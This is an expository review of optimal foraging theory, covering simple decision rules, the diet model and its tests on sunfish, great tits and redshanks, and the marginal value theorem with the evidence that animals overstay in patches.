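The phenotypic and behavioral gambits can fail separately. The phenotypic gambit looked fairly safe for a honeybee's load because the bee adjusts its load to circumstances. But the model leaves out the mechanism the bee needs to make that adjustment. Models of flexible behavior therefore rely less on the phenotypic gambit and more on the behavioral one.

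Fawcett and colleagues wanted biologists to treat the mechanism, such as a learning rule, as the target of selection. They asked for a systematic theory of how learning rules evolve, experiments on learning outside feeding, and evidence on whether individuals with different rules differ in fitness. McNamara and Houston (2009), in *Integrating function and mechanism*, had already called for biologists to study a behavior's function and mechanism together. A modeler who does this first asks which mechanism would evolve in a realistically complicated environment, then asks what an animal with that mechanism would do in an experiment.

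### A cheap rule that comes close

Anthony Janetos and Blaine Cole argued in 1981 that animals may be only imperfectly optimal. The best decision often requires a lot of information and processing, while a simple rule may do nearly as well. Selection for the last few percent of performance is then weak, and any added drawback of the better method could cancel its advantage. So a biologist who finds that an animal does nearly as well as possible cannot conclude that it does what the optimality model describes.

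In *Patch leaving in humans*, for example, Hutchinson, Wilke and Todd (2008) designed a computer game in which players fish at a series of ponds, each stocked with about ten fish on average. Every fish has a 0.5 percent chance per second of surfacing, so catches become rarer as a pond empties. Moving to a new pond usually takes 25 seconds.

The best time to leave depends on how the fish are distributed. If all ponds hold nearly the same number, a player should leave after catching a certain number. If the fish are scattered at random, a player should leave after a fixed time, whatever the catch. If some ponds are much richer than others, each catch makes it more likely that the pond is a rich one, so the player should stay longer.

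A player could instead leave whenever a fixed time, between 31 and 40 seconds depending on the ponds, has passed without a catch. This giving-up rule requires only a clock that restarts with each fish. In simulations it brought in 88 to 97 percent of the best possible catch. Hutchinson and colleagues also simulated what happens when a forager keeps its old policy in a new environment:

| Policy suited to | Used in | Optimal policy for the old ponds | Giving-up rule | Fixed time |
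|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even ponds | Even ponds | 100% | 88% | 95% |
| Even ponds | Uneven ponds | 41% | 97% | 90% |
| Uneven ponds | Uneven ponds | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| Uneven ponds | Even ponds | 85% | 87% | 95% |

The percentages are shares of the best possible catch in the ponds where the forager ends up. The 41 percent is low because a forager that waits for a set number of fish will wait a very long time at a pond that never held that many.

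Selection might favor a simple rule where environments vary, even if the optimal policy were no harder to use. But simple rules are not always more robust. When only the travel time between uneven ponds changed, the policy that had been optimal before the change still brought in 99 percent of the best possible catch, while the giving-up rule brought in 96 percent.

### Wasps, starlings and pigeons

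In the best-known experiments on misfiring rules, animals make choices that seem to leave them worse off. Jane Brockmann, who helped model the nesting of digger wasps, watched great golden digger wasps at three sites over six breeding seasons. A female stocks her burrow with paralyzed katydids (relatives of crickets) for her young to eat. In 5 to 15 percent of cases, two females stock the same burrow, often without meeting, because both are usually away hunting. When they meet, they fight for 2 to 16 minutes, and the loser often leaves for good.

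Suppose two wasps fight over a burrow that holds five katydids, two brought by wasp A and three by wasp B. The winner gets all five, so Richard Dawkins and Brockmann expected both wasps to fight equally hard. They reported in a 1980 paper that the wasp that had brought fewer katydids usually gave up first, and that the length of the fight depended on how many the loser had brought, not on how many the burrow held. The wasps seemed to commit what Dawkins called the Concorde fallacy, after the airliner that Britain and France kept paying for because they had already spent so much on it.

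The starling experiments concern memory. In 2004 Barnaby Marsh, Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Alex Kacelnik trained starlings to use two equally good food sources. The birds encountered one source only when hungry and the other only after eating. When the researchers later offered both at once, the birds preferred the source they had encountered when hungry, even if they were no longer hungry. Lorena Pompilio and Kacelnik reported in 2005 that starlings could prefer this source even when its food took longer to arrive. A model whose currency is energy per minute predicts no preference in the first experiment and a preference for the faster source in the second.

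A starling would behave this way if it remembered how much a food source had benefited it rather than how much food the source had provided. Suppose a meal raises a hungry bird's chance of surviving the night by 10 percentage points and a fed bird's by 2. The starling would then value a source it had used when hungry five times as highly as one it had used when fed, even though the meals were identical.

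In *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues describe simulations in which selection favors this kind of memory. It evolves where rich and poor periods alternate slowly, different food sources are best in each, and animals cannot tell directly which kind of period they are in. Hunger is then a clue that the period is poor, which is when a good choice matters most. Insects and fish show the same preference as starlings, but the simulations show only that this explanation is possible.

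Pigeons can prefer an option that gives them less food if it comes with signals that predict whether they will be fed. In 2010 Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall let pigeons choose between two options. After the first, a light of one color came on in 20 percent of trials, and food always followed 10 seconds later. In the other 80 percent, a different color came on and no food followed. After the second option, the color did not predict food, which followed half the time. The pigeons strongly preferred the first option, although it gave them 60 percent less food. In a 2011 experiment, pigeons preferred an option that gave an average of two pellets with informative signals to one that always gave three, but they switched to the three pellets when the signals no longer predicted the outcome.

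The pigeons could not use the information, because they had to wait out the 10 seconds anyway. Marco Vasconcelos, Tiago Monteiro and Kacelnik suggested in 2015 that animals in nature can usually use such information. For example, a predator that sees its prey escape can abandon the chase and look for something else.

A simple calculation, which is not theirs, shows when such a preference would pay. Let s be the number of seconds an animal needs to find its next opportunity. If it can leave as soon as it sees the bad signal, it waits 10 seconds in only a fifth of cases, or 2 seconds on average. The two options then yield

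informative: 0.2 / (s + 2)
uninformative: 0.5 / (s + 10)

meals per second. The informative option is better if s is less than about 3.3 seconds. In the laboratory every trial takes s + 10 seconds, so the uninformative option always yields two and a half times as much. The calculation supports the proposal only for animals that find new opportunities very quickly, or that leave search time out of account when they learn what an option is worth.

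Those who explain behavior by rules disagree about how many rules an animal has. Zentall attributes several odd preferences to heuristics, or mental shortcuts. For example, some animals prefer one piece of good food to the same piece plus a less attractive one, perhaps because they average the two. Vasconcelos, González and Macías, in *Evolved Psychological Mechanisms as Constraints on Optimization*, ask where averaging would be useful and how the animal knows when to use it. An animal with a special rule for every problem would need another mechanism to choose among them. Vasconcelos and his colleagues suspect that people who look for such rules are making their own behavioral gambit by assuming that existing mechanisms would not prevent a custom-made rule from evolving. They expect a few general learning processes to explain more. The answer may differ between species, since a recent model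 suggests that larger nervous systems can favor both more learning and more instincts.

### An optimum with more constraints

Optimality modelers can reply that limits on information and computation are constraints like any other. Dawkins later suggested that the wasps' behavior might be "an optimum, given certain constraints". If a wasp cannot tell how many katydids a burrow holds but can keep track of how many she brought, her own contribution is the best estimate she has.

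This suggestion is reasonable, but there are other ways to explain the behavior as optimal. Fagerström (1982), in *Maternal Investment, Female Rivalry, and a Fallacy*, argued that the wasps commit no fallacy. In the 1990s, Ronald Coleman and Mart Gross similarly argued that wasp B should fight harder than wasp A even if both knew that the burrow held five katydids. Wasp B has used up more of her lifetime's energy on the burrow and has less left for stocking another, so this one is worth more to her.

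Jokela and Vuorisalo (1992), in *How to Rescue the Concorde Fallacy*, objected to judging a single decision by an animal's entire life. They argued that a wasp's mistake is still a mistake even if the wasp makes up for it later. They proposed that an animal commits the fallacy if it continues a definite activity after the cost exceeds the benefit. Coleman and Gross answered that their own principle applied to single decisions too, because the resources an animal has left affect what a burrow is worth to it now.

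Both optimality accounts explain the fights that Dawkins and Brockmann observed, so those fights are not evidence for either. To distinguish the accounts, an experimenter could try to get a wasp to carry in katydids she had not hunted. These extra katydids should make her fight harder if she fights according to the number she brought in, but should make little difference if she fights according to the effort she has spent.

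The burden of computation is harder to test. In the fishing game, the giving-up rule is the best choice for uneven ponds if the more complicated policy would use up more than 3 percent of the catch. For even ponds, it would have to use up more than 12 percent. A modeler who is free to assume either figure can call the rule optimal in both cases, but this only protects the model from refutation. For the explanation to add anything, the modeler would have to measure the burden separately, as physiologists have measured the energy a loaded bee uses. Limits on what an animal can perceive are much easier to measure, and the reply is stronger when it relies on them.

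### Models that are approximate on purpose

Some modelers have stopped looking for the exact optimum. *Suboptimal foraging theory* (Railsback 2022) argues that there often isn't one. When many different animals compete, the best choice for each depends on what all the others will do, and no modeler can calculate that in advance. Railsback still assumes that animals act to increase their future fitness, but models them as using rough predictions to do so.

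One of Railsback's examples has five feeding sites and lasts ten days. At site 2, an animal has a 20 percent chance of finding food each day and a 95 percent chance of surviving predators. At site 3, the chances are 35 and 85 percent. An animal that stayed at site 2 for all ten days would have about a 60 percent chance of escaping predators, compared with 20 percent at site 3, but it would be more likely to starve. Solving the problem exactly requires working out the best sequence of sites for every level of energy reserves.

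Railsback's animals instead assume, falsely, that conditions will stay as they are today and that they will remain at their chosen site until day 10. They choose again each day. Their choices and survival come very close to the optimum. They begin at site 3 and, unless they have been unlucky, move to safer sites later.

The same method works when the animals compete. In one version, each catch reduces the next animal's chance of finding food at that site by 1 percent. Some animals then use site 4, which is more dangerous than site 3 and initially has no more food. This supports the idea that crude rules can produce good behavior, but Railsback devised these rules, and nobody has shown that real animals use them.

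Frankenhuis et al. (2019) recommend reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behavior by trial and error, for studying simple rules in environments too complicated for exact methods. Railsback worries that behavior learned this way solves only the problems met in training, whereas ecologists mostly want to predict responses to new conditions. Critics of optimality models likewise worry that evolved rules solve only the problems animals met as the rules evolved.

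Recent theoretical work also suggests that some imperfect learning may not be due to costs. In one model, individuals differ in how strongly payoffs influence what they do next, and this sensitivity evolves. In many games where individuals gain by cheating, sensitivity increases without limit. But in contests like the one between fighters and yielders, it can stop increasing at a moderate level, or the population can split into more and less sensitive individuals. An individual that responds slowly may gain if its opponents adjust to it.

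### Tests in unfamiliar environments

If animals follow rules, they should make mistakes when an experimenter puts them in conditions unlike those in which the rules evolved. But optimality modelers also expect animals to behave poorly in strange surroundings, and can attribute this to evolutionary lag, so mistakes alone do not settle the dispute. The better test is whether a proposed rule predicts which mistakes the animal will make.

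Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik ran a test of this kind on starlings. If the birds value signals because bad news normally lets an animal leave early, a signal that comes just before the outcome should be worth little, because it saves almost no waiting time. The starlings preferred the option with less food when the signal came right after their choice, but not when it came just before the outcome. They could not use the information in either case, so a model in which they maximize food in the experiment predicts that they would choose the option with more food both times.

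Comparisons between species are less clear so far. Honeybees that expect a 50 percent sugar solution are more likely to abandon a 20 percent solution than bees that have only had the weaker one. Fawcett and colleagues expect some biases of this kind to be strongest in animals whose food comes in short-lived clumps, such as nectar and fruit. Researchers have found the honeybees' bias in bumblebees, starlings and several mammals, but not in goldfish, toads, pond turtles, chickens or pigeons. The bees fit the prediction, but the pattern might also reflect which species are related.

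Breeding animals in different environments would be a more direct test, and Fawcett and colleagues suggest using fruit flies or nematode worms. For example, an experimenter could keep two populations of flies whose food supply switches between rich and poor periods, with a different food source best in each type of period. In one population the chance of a switch is 10 percent per day, so each period lasts ten days on average. In the other it is 50 percent, so today's supply can't be used to predict tomorrow's. After many generations, the experimenter would raise flies from both populations under the same steady conditions and offer them two equally good foods, one of which they had first encountered when hungry. If the starlings' preference comes from a rule suited to slow changes, a similar preference should be stronger in flies from the first population. A model based only on the conditions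 of the final test predicts no difference.

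## Which prey to eat: the diet model and its tests

The diet model predicts which prey an animal should take and which it should ignore. Biologists have tested it on many species since the 1970s, so its record helps show how often optimality models succeed. The starling and pigeon experiments are a poorer guide because researchers designed them to find situations in which animals choose badly.

### When to ignore food

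Suppose a forager searches for two types of prey and meets them one at a time. An item of type 1 contains E₁ units of energy and takes h₁ seconds to handle (catch and eat). An item of type 2 contains E₂ units and takes h₂ seconds. A prey type's profitability is its energy divided by its handling time, and type 1 is more profitable. For each second of searching, the forager meets λ₁ items of type 1 and λ₂ items of type 2 on average. It cannot search while handling prey.

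The forager should always take type 1. The decision variable is p, the probability that it takes an item of type 2 when it meets one. Each second of searching then brings in λ₁E₁ + pλ₂E₂ units of energy and leads to λ₁h₁ + pλ₂h₂ seconds of handling, so the rate of intake is

R = (λ₁E₁ + pλ₂E₂) / (1 + λ₁h₁ + pλ₂h₂).

A forager that ignores type 2 has p = 0 and gets λ₁E₁/(1 + λ₁h₁). If it stops to eat an item of type 2, it gets E₂/h₂ for as long as the handling takes. It should therefore ignore type 2 when

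λ₁E₁/(1 + λ₁h₁) > E₂/h₂.

For example, let E₁ = 10, h₁ = 5, E₂ = 4 and h₂ = 4. Solving for λ₁, as Křivan (2010), in *Evolutionary stability of optimal foraging*, does, gives the threshold

E₂/(E₁h₂ − E₂h₁) = 4/(40 − 20) = 0.2.

If the forager meets the better prey more than once every five seconds of searching, it should ignore the poorer prey. The table shows its intake, in units of energy per second, above and below that rate.

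| Better prey met per second (λ₁) | Takes only the better prey | Takes both, λ₂ = 0.5 | Takes both, λ₂ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.33 | 1.20 | 1.04 |

One of the model's two surprising predictions is that the abundance of the poorer prey doesn't affect whether a forager should eat it, since λ₂ does not appear in the inequality. In the bottom row, a forager that takes everything does worse when the poorer prey is more common, because it spends more of its time eating prey it should ignore.

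The other is that acceptance is all or nothing, which biologists call the zero-one rule. In the bottom row, when λ₂ is 0.5, a forager that took half of the poorer prey it met would get 1.25, more than if it took all of it but less than if it took none. Taking only some of the poorer prey does as well as taking all or none only when λ₁ is exactly 0.2.

With more than two types, the forager should rank them by profitability and add them to its diet in that order, stopping before the first type whose profitability is below the intake rate it already gets from the better ones. The model makes a qualitative prediction, that diets narrow as good prey becomes more common, and a quantitative one, the abundance of better prey at which each type drops out.

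### Sunfish in pools and great tits at a conveyor belt

Werner and Hall (1974), in *Optimal Foraging and the Size Selection of Prey by the Bluegill Sunfish*, tested the model on a North American freshwater fish. They stocked pools with different numbers of water fleas (*Daphnia*) of several sizes. A fish can see a large water flea from farther away than a small one, so large ones make up a greater share of the prey it meets than of the prey in the pool. Werner and Hall corrected for this and estimated the search and handling times from feeding experiments.

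When water fleas were scarce, the bluegills ate all sizes as they encountered them. As water fleas became more abundant, the fish dropped the smaller sizes one by one. With 25 water fleas of each of four sizes in a pool, they ate about 80 of the second-largest size for every 100 of the largest. With 300 or 350 of each of three sizes in a larger pool, at about four times the density, they ate about 23 for every 100. After comparing the results quantitatively with the model, Werner and Hall concluded that the changes in diet maximized the fish's return on their foraging time.

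A much simpler rule, chasing whichever prey looks biggest, can produce nearly the same diets. O'Brien, Slade and Vinyard (1976), in *Apparent Size as the Determinant of Prey Selection by Bluegill Sunfish*, gave single bluegills a choice between two water fleas at different distances. A water flea 1 mm long at 10 cm looks as big to the fish as one 2 mm long at 20 cm. When the two clearly differed in apparent size, the fish nearly always chased the one that looked bigger, whether or not it was actually bigger. When water fleas are abundant, a large one is usually close enough to look biggest, so a fish that follows this rule eats mostly large ones.

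When O'Brien and his coauthors simulated such a fish in Werner and Hall's pools, the simulated diets matched the real ones well in every experiment but one, which Werner and Hall had not repeated. The rule requires no information about energy or handling time. It also makes the diet narrow gradually, while the diet model makes it narrow in steps. The bluegills' diets are therefore good evidence for the qualitative prediction, but weaker evidence that the fish compare rates of intake. O'Brien and his coauthors thought that their rule might maximize the energy a fish gains relative to the energy it uses, but nobody had the measurements to check.

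The great tit experiment gave researchers more control. In *Optimal prey selection in the Great Tit (Parus major)*, Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues (1977) offered five captive birds two types of mealworm prey on a moving belt. They could set how often a bird met each type, and the bird could not use up the supply.

When both types came rarely, the birds took both. When the better type came more often, they became selective and ignored the poorer type, however often it came. This result supports the more surprising of the model's qualitative predictions. The zero-one rule requires the birds to switch in a single step, but they did not.

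Later researchers could repeat only some of this. Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003), in *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*, also used a belt but put the prey on it in random order, so that a bird could not predict the next item. They tested the birds at four encounter rates. In 95 percent of cases the birds took the better prey when they met it. Their treatment of the poorer prey changed in the right direction:

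- When the better prey was rarer than the threshold, the birds' behavior did not differ significantly from always taking the poorer prey in 77 percent of cases.
- When the better prey was more common than the threshold, it did differ significantly in 67 percent of cases.

These percentages make the model look more accurate than it was. A bird's choices could differ significantly from always taking the poorer prey even if it still took a good deal of it, and no bird stopped taking it completely. Interviewed for *Revisiting Krebs et al. 1977* (Sridhar 2017), Krebs said he had no reason to doubt the original results, but that other researchers had corrected the theory in 1981 and that the 2003 experiment had not fully reproduced the results.

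### Why animals sometimes take the poorer prey

An animal shows a partial preference when it takes a type of prey on some encounters and ignores it on others. Partial preferences turned up in so many experiments that explaining them became a research topic of its own.

One explanation is that animals have imperfect information. Suppose the forager in the example meets the better prey 0.22 times per second, just above the threshold, but its estimates of this rate are spread evenly between 0.17 and 0.27. If it applies the zero-one rule to its latest estimate, it will take 30 percent of the poorer prey it meets. When λ₂ is 0.5, these mistakes reduce its intake by only about 1 percent, so selection for better estimates would be weak. A forager with limited memory would make similar mistakes, since it would average over only its last few encounters.

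Krebs and his coauthors preferred a different explanation, that the birds were sampling. A bird that never tries the poorer prey cannot find out whether that prey has become more profitable, so eating it occasionally may be worth the time. The classic model excludes sampling because it assumes the forager already knows everything relevant.

A bird may also have trouble telling the prey apart. Houston, Krebs and Erichsen (1980), in *Optimal prey choice and discrimination time in the great tit*, added the time a bird needs to distinguish large pieces of mealworm from small ones. If that time is long enough, a bird may do better to eat whatever it has picked up. Getty and Krebs, in *Lagging partial preference for cryptic prey*, treated camouflaged prey as a signal detection problem, like deciding whether a faint blip on a radar screen is an aircraft. In their model, the best policy is to attack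 some of the time, at a rate that depends on how common each type of prey is. When they changed how common each type was without warning, great tits adjusted in the predicted direction but too slowly. The birds' behavior best suited the average conditions of the past several hours, including some of the previous day.

Křivan proposed that competition between foragers can cause partial preferences. If every forager ignores the poorer prey, together they may eat so much of the better prey that it falls below the threshold for specializing, and each forager then does better by taking both. But when they all take both, they have less time to eat the better prey, which can recover until specializing is better again. Over a range of population sizes, the ESS is to take the poorer prey on some encounters. This may explain partial preferences in the wild, but not at a conveyor belt, where the birds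 have no competitors and cannot deplete the prey.

The explanations for partial preferences make different predictions. Birds that are sampling should take less of the poorer prey after a long period without change, whereas birds that are confusing the two types should take less of it when an experimenter makes the types look more different. Without such tests, a modeler could use one explanation or another to excuse almost any partial preference, which is the charge of untestability again. Krebs and his coauthors wrote in 1977 that nobody could distinguish mistakes from deliberate sampling without a specific model of sampling, and Krebs told Sridhar that researchers later developed one.

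### The record across many studies

Stephens and Krebs's 1986 tally, which found 11 quantitative fits in 125 studies, covers tests of the rule for leaving a patch as well as tests of the diet model. The success rate would be higher without the studies that did not set out to test a quantitative prediction. But Stephens and Krebs accepted the original researchers' interpretations of their results, and other biologists have disputed some of the 11 successes.

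The diet model's record looks quite different when its predictions are considered separately, as Stephens did in 1990:

| Prediction | Record |
|---|---|
| Animals prefer the more profitable prey | Supported in over 75 percent of relevant studies, by Gray's count |
| The abundance of a prey type does not affect whether animals take it | Mixed, though Stephens thought the better studies tended to support it |
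| Animals take a given type always or never | Consistently rejected |

All three predictions are qualitative, so the model's failures are more than small numerical errors. Stephens pointed out that the successful prediction is the one modelers would expect to survive changes in the model's assumptions. The zero-one rule is much more fragile, and in 1985 Stephens showed that it disappears if the model allows an animal's choices to vary at all.

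Gray, the harshest of the 1987 reviewers, dismissed the prediction that animals prefer profitable prey as trivially obvious. Schoener rightly answered that ecologists had not found it obvious before the theory existed. But Gray's complaint still has some force, because many other models make the same prediction, so confirming it cannot show that animals maximize their rate of intake.

Opinions of optimal foraging theory have changed fairly little since the 1970s. Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov concluded in their 1977 review, *Optimal Foraging: A Selective Review of Theory and Tests*, that the available data supported the simple models reasonably well. More than forty years later, Pyke (2019) judged in *Optimal Foraging Theory* that the theory had succeeded in its qualitative predictions but "less so quantitatively".

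### A field test that came undone

A recent re-analysis of a field test of the diet model shows why it is risky to take a study's conclusions at face value. John Goss-Custard published the test in *Animal Behaviour* in 1977. Over three winters, he had watched redshanks, wading birds that pull worms out of mud, on 16 mudflats in southern England and South Wales. The birds ate many small worms only where large ones were scarce, and a simulation suggested that this maximized their intake.

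For the 1977 test, Goss-Custard had to do the statistics by hand, so he reduced thousands of observations to one average per site. In *Foraging by Common Redshanks Tringa totanus on the Polychaete Worms*, Goss-Custard, Whitt and colleagues (2026) regrouped the original records into 107 daily averages. A simple analysis reproduced the old result that redshanks took fewer small worms when they were getting more food from large ones. But when the researchers allowed for season, tide and temperature, the relationship reversed. They now describe the 1977 test as "spuriously successful".

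Goss-Custard and his coauthors also found that the original model had wrongly treated two species of worm as a single food. The redshanks' intake rose with the density of ragworms but fell sharply with the density of catworms. Catworms prey on ragworms, and the researchers suggest that ragworms escape them by moving more than 5 cm down, out of reach of a redshank's 4 cm bill.

The re-analysis removes one of the diet model's early successes outside the laboratory, one that anyone counting successes from published conclusions would have included. It does not show that redshanks feed inefficiently. In laboratory experiments that Goss-Custard published in 1978, captive redshanks changed their response to small prey according to how abundant large prey was.

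### Prey that can escape

The ragworms' apparent retreat is an example of a wider problem. In 2001 Andrew Sih and Bent Christensen reviewed more than a hundred tests of the diet model and found that it usually worked for animals that eat immobile food, such as seeds, nectar and clams, but often failed for predators of mobile prey. Great tits at a conveyor belt belong in the first group because pieces of mealworm cannot escape.

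Sih and Christensen argued that a predator's diet depends on the behavior of its prey as well as on its own choices. Mobile prey differ in how often they come within reach and how often they escape. A predator may therefore eat mostly slow prey even if it attacks everything it sees.

Escapes also change which prey a predator should take. In the earlier example, suppose that the five seconds of handling for type 1 include two seconds of chasing and three of eating, and that type 2 never escapes. If half of the type 1 prey escape, an average chase yields 5 units of energy and takes 3.5 seconds, including any eating. The threshold then rises from 0.2 to about 0.67 encounters per second. If four out of five escape, an average chase yields 2 units in 2.6 seconds, and type 2 becomes the more profitable prey. A biologist who timed only successful chases would predict the wrong diet, even for a predator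 that chose perfectly.

Prey may also respond to the predator's choices. Lima, Mitchell and Roth (2003), in *Predators feeding on behaviourally responsive prey*, modeled two types of prey, each of which becomes more watchful as a predator concentrates on it. Specializing makes the preferred prey harder to catch, so the predator often does better with a broader diet. If it meets both types together, or has to spend time stalking, a partial preference can be best. In some cases with stalking, it should even prefer the type that would be less profitable if neither were watchful.

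Immobile prey can have drawbacks that the standard currency leaves out. Oystercatchers usually reject large cockles, even though these should be more profitable than medium-sized ones. Goss-Custard and his coauthors attribute this to the risk of bill damage, which could harm a bird far more than missing one meal.

Field biologists also have trouble separating a predator's choices from its encounters. Stephens warned that stomach contents are poor evidence of choice, because they depend on where the animal searched and what it met there as well as on what it accepted. Prey types may also not match species, since a bird may treat two sizes of one caterpillar species as different types and two species that look alike as a single type. A broad diet is compatible with the model if good prey is scarce. The ecologist John DeLong suggested in 2021 that this may be why most predators have broad diets.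 To test that idea, a biologist would have to watch hunts, record which prey the predator ignored, and compare its choices when good prey was scarce and when it was plentiful.

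## When to leave a patch: the marginal value theorem and overstaying

The diet model assumes that a forager's choices do not change how often it meets prey. But many foragers feed in patches that they gradually empty, such as berry bushes, and must decide when to move on. Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem of 1976 gives the best time to leave. Biologists have tested it on animals ranging from diving beetles to gibbons. Most respond to changes in their surroundings roughly as the theorem predicts, but they tend to stay in patches too long.

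### The theorem

Suppose that a forager gains g(t) units of energy from a patch in t seconds and needs T seconds to travel to the next patch. If all patches are alike, its long-term rate of intake is

R(t) = g(t) / (T + t).

This rate is highest when its slope is zero, which happens when

g′(t) = g(t) / (T + t).

Here g′(t) is the forager's current intake rate, the energy it gets per second at time t. The right-hand side is its average intake rate, including travel time. Staying raises the average until the current rate falls to meet it and lowers the average after that, so the forager should leave when the two are equal.

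A simple curve for a patch that runs down is g(t) = Gt/(a + t), where G is all the food in the patch and a is the time the forager needs to find half of it. The rate of intake is then

R(t) = G / (t + aT/t + a + T).

Only t + aT/t depends on the length of the stay, and it is smallest when t = √(aT). If a is 40 seconds and T is 10 seconds, the best stay is 20 seconds. The table shows what happens with other lengths of stay when the patch holds 90 units.

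| Stay (seconds) | Food gained | Current intake at departure | Average intake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.0 | 1.44 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 30.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 38.6 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| 40 | 45.0 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

Leaving 10 seconds early reduces the forager's intake by 10 percent, while staying 10 seconds late reduces it by only 3.6 percent. The forager would have to stay 20 seconds too long to lose 10 percent.

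The theorem predicts longer stays when patches are farther apart. If the trip takes 40 seconds instead of 10, the best stay doubles to 40 seconds. Where patches differ in quality, the forager should leave each one when its intake rate falls to the average for the whole habitat. If half of the patches hold 120 units and half hold 60, with a unchanged and T = 10 seconds, the forager should stay about 27 seconds in a rich patch and 8 in a poor one, leaving each when its intake rate falls to about 1.06 units per second.

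These predictions depend on assumptions that many animals violate. Dunning (1990), in *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*, pointed out that a bird searching a patch systematically never covers the same ground twice, so its intake may stay constant until it has searched the whole patch. Such a bird has no reason to leave early, and a researcher who assumes that its intake declines will wrongly conclude that it overstays. Eliassen (2009) noted that the theorem also doesn't explain how a forager could get the knowledge it needs about its habitat.

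### Dung flies and starlings

In an early application of the same reasoning, Parker predicted how long a male dung fly should copulate. The patch is a female, the food is the eggs the male fertilizes, and the travel time is the time he needs to guard her and find another. Parker (2021) reports in *How Soon Hath Time…* that males in his study population fertilized an average of 0.23 eggs per minute.

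The flies copulated for about five minutes less than predicted. If a male's share of the eggs approaches its limit exponentially, leaving five minutes early reduces the number of eggs he fertilizes per minute by only about half a percent.

In a 1984 study, Kacelnik gave wild starlings that were feeding chicks a single patch that delivered mealworms at a declining rate. The length of their visits varied widely, and they stayed longer than the theorem predicts more often than they left early. Their behavior best fit the hypothesis that they maximize the energy available for the chicks' growth. Whether a parent stays too long may therefore depend on which currency the model assumes it maximizes.

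### A consistent error

Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, collected the studies that had tested the theorem's quantitative predictions. In 26 of them, Nonacs could tell how the animals' behavior compared with the prediction:

| Result | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Matched the prediction | 3 |
| Mostly stayed too long | 19 |
| Mostly left too early | 2 |
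| Did both about equally | 2 |

In another seven studies, the animals' behavior did not fit the theorem, but Nonacs could not determine whether they stayed too long or left too early. In one of these studies, tree sparrows spent about the same time in patches of every quality.

If animals were equally likely to err in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 2 would occur about once in 4,500 surveys. That figure holds only if the studies are independent, and several used pigeons in similar apparatus. Nonacs also relied on the original researchers' calculations without checking them. Even so, random mistakes by the animals or the researchers are unlikely to explain the pattern.

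The size of the error varies greatly. Bluegill sunfish stayed 4 to 157 percent longer than predicted, while 11 of 12 starlings in a laboratory experiment published in 1994 matched the prediction. *Info-Gap Robust-Satisficing Model of Foraging Behavior* (Carmel and Ben-Haim, 2005) reports that in Cowie's experiment with great tits, the average stay was about right under five sets of conditions and 20 to 50 percent too long under seven. Downy woodpeckers searched too many holes in empty patches. Besides the dung flies, the only animals that mostly left early were queen bumblebees, and their error was not statistically significant.

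Later experiments have mostly found overstaying in rodents and people too. Kane and colleagues (2019), in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, called it "almost ubiquitous". *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils* (2024) tested 52 people and 18 gerbils. Some people tended to overstay, but the gerbils did not. The two species did different tasks, however, so the difference may be because the gerbils' task was easier.

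People do not always overstay either. Pacheco-Cobos, Winterhalder and colleagues (2019) used GPS to follow Nahua people gathering mushrooms. The gatherers left a patch after a predictable time without a find, which matched the theoretical optimum. They were doing a familiar task in a real landscape, while most participants in experiments play an unfamiliar game.

### Danger and hunger

Nonacs suspected that the theorem underestimates how long animals stay in a patch because it leaves out predators and the forager's condition. He simulated a forager whose patches initially held 12, 8 or 4 prey. Any patch could hide an ambush predator. The chance of meeting it was 10 percent in the first period and fell the longer the forager stayed unharmed. Each move carried a 5 percent risk of death.

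Nonacs used dynamic programming to find the best decision for every level of energy reserves. He then calculated how well a forager that followed the theorem would do, as a percentage of the best possible fitness:

| Measure of fitness | Ambush predators and risky travel | Equal danger everywhere and no added risk in travel |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 21% | 98% |
| Food for offspring | 78% | 99% |
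| Mating | 45% | 91% |

A forager that follows the theorem does badly in the middle column because it moves too often. A patch where nothing has attacked the forager is probably safe, while the next one may not be. Constant danger has little effect, because the forager cannot reduce it by staying.

In the example with 90 units of food per patch, the best stay rises from 20 seconds to 30 if the danger of each trip is as bad as losing about 9 units of food. But if travel is safe and each second in the patch carries a danger equivalent to losing half a unit, the best stay falls to about 15 seconds. In experiments by Joel Brown and colleagues, kangaroo rats and fox squirrels used patches less when the risk of predation was higher. Predation therefore explains overstaying only if moving is more dangerous than staying, which a biologist has to establish separately.

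Hunger also affected patch use in Nonacs's simulations. Foragers with large reserves generally emptied patches further because they could put safety before food. Blue jays in an experiment similarly overstayed more after researchers had fed them. That result counts against the idea that jays overstay because hunger makes them expect little food elsewhere.

Danger is a weaker explanation for the laboratory results, since most of the animals in the surveyed experiments faced no predators. They might still follow a rule that evolved where moving was dangerous, but that idea needs separate evidence. Danger also seems an unlikely reason for people to linger in a computer game.

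### Mistakes and random departures

An animal that cannot time its departures exactly may do best to aim late, because leaving early lowers its intake rate more than leaving late does. Suppose that the forager in the example always leaves either 10 seconds before or 10 seconds after its target time, with equal probability. Its best target is then about 24 seconds, which gives it an average intake of 0.951 units per second, compared with 0.943 for a target of 20 seconds.

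This could explain modest overstaying, but it less easily explains a stay more than twice the predicted length, unless the animal's timing is very poor or the gain curve has a different shape.

Staying too long can be a worse mistake than leaving too early. In 1990 Bernard Roitberg modeled female fruit flies that search trees for fruit to lay their eggs in. "Optimists" overestimate how often they will find another tree, and "pessimists" underestimate it. Both did nearly as well as possible when their errors were small or moderate, but pessimists did worse when the errors were large. Roitberg predicted that optimists would be more common in nature, and observations confirmed this. Optimists should normally leave a tree sooner, so their advantage does not explain why many of the flies stayed too long.

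A forager might also leave at random. Adler and Kotar (1999), in *Departure time versus departure rate*, analyzed a "blundering" forager that is equally likely to leave at every moment. In some environments it stays longer on average than a forager that can choose the best moment, but this depends on how patches are depleted. With the gain curve in the example, a blundering forager does best with an average stay of about 17 seconds, compared with 20 for a forager that can choose.

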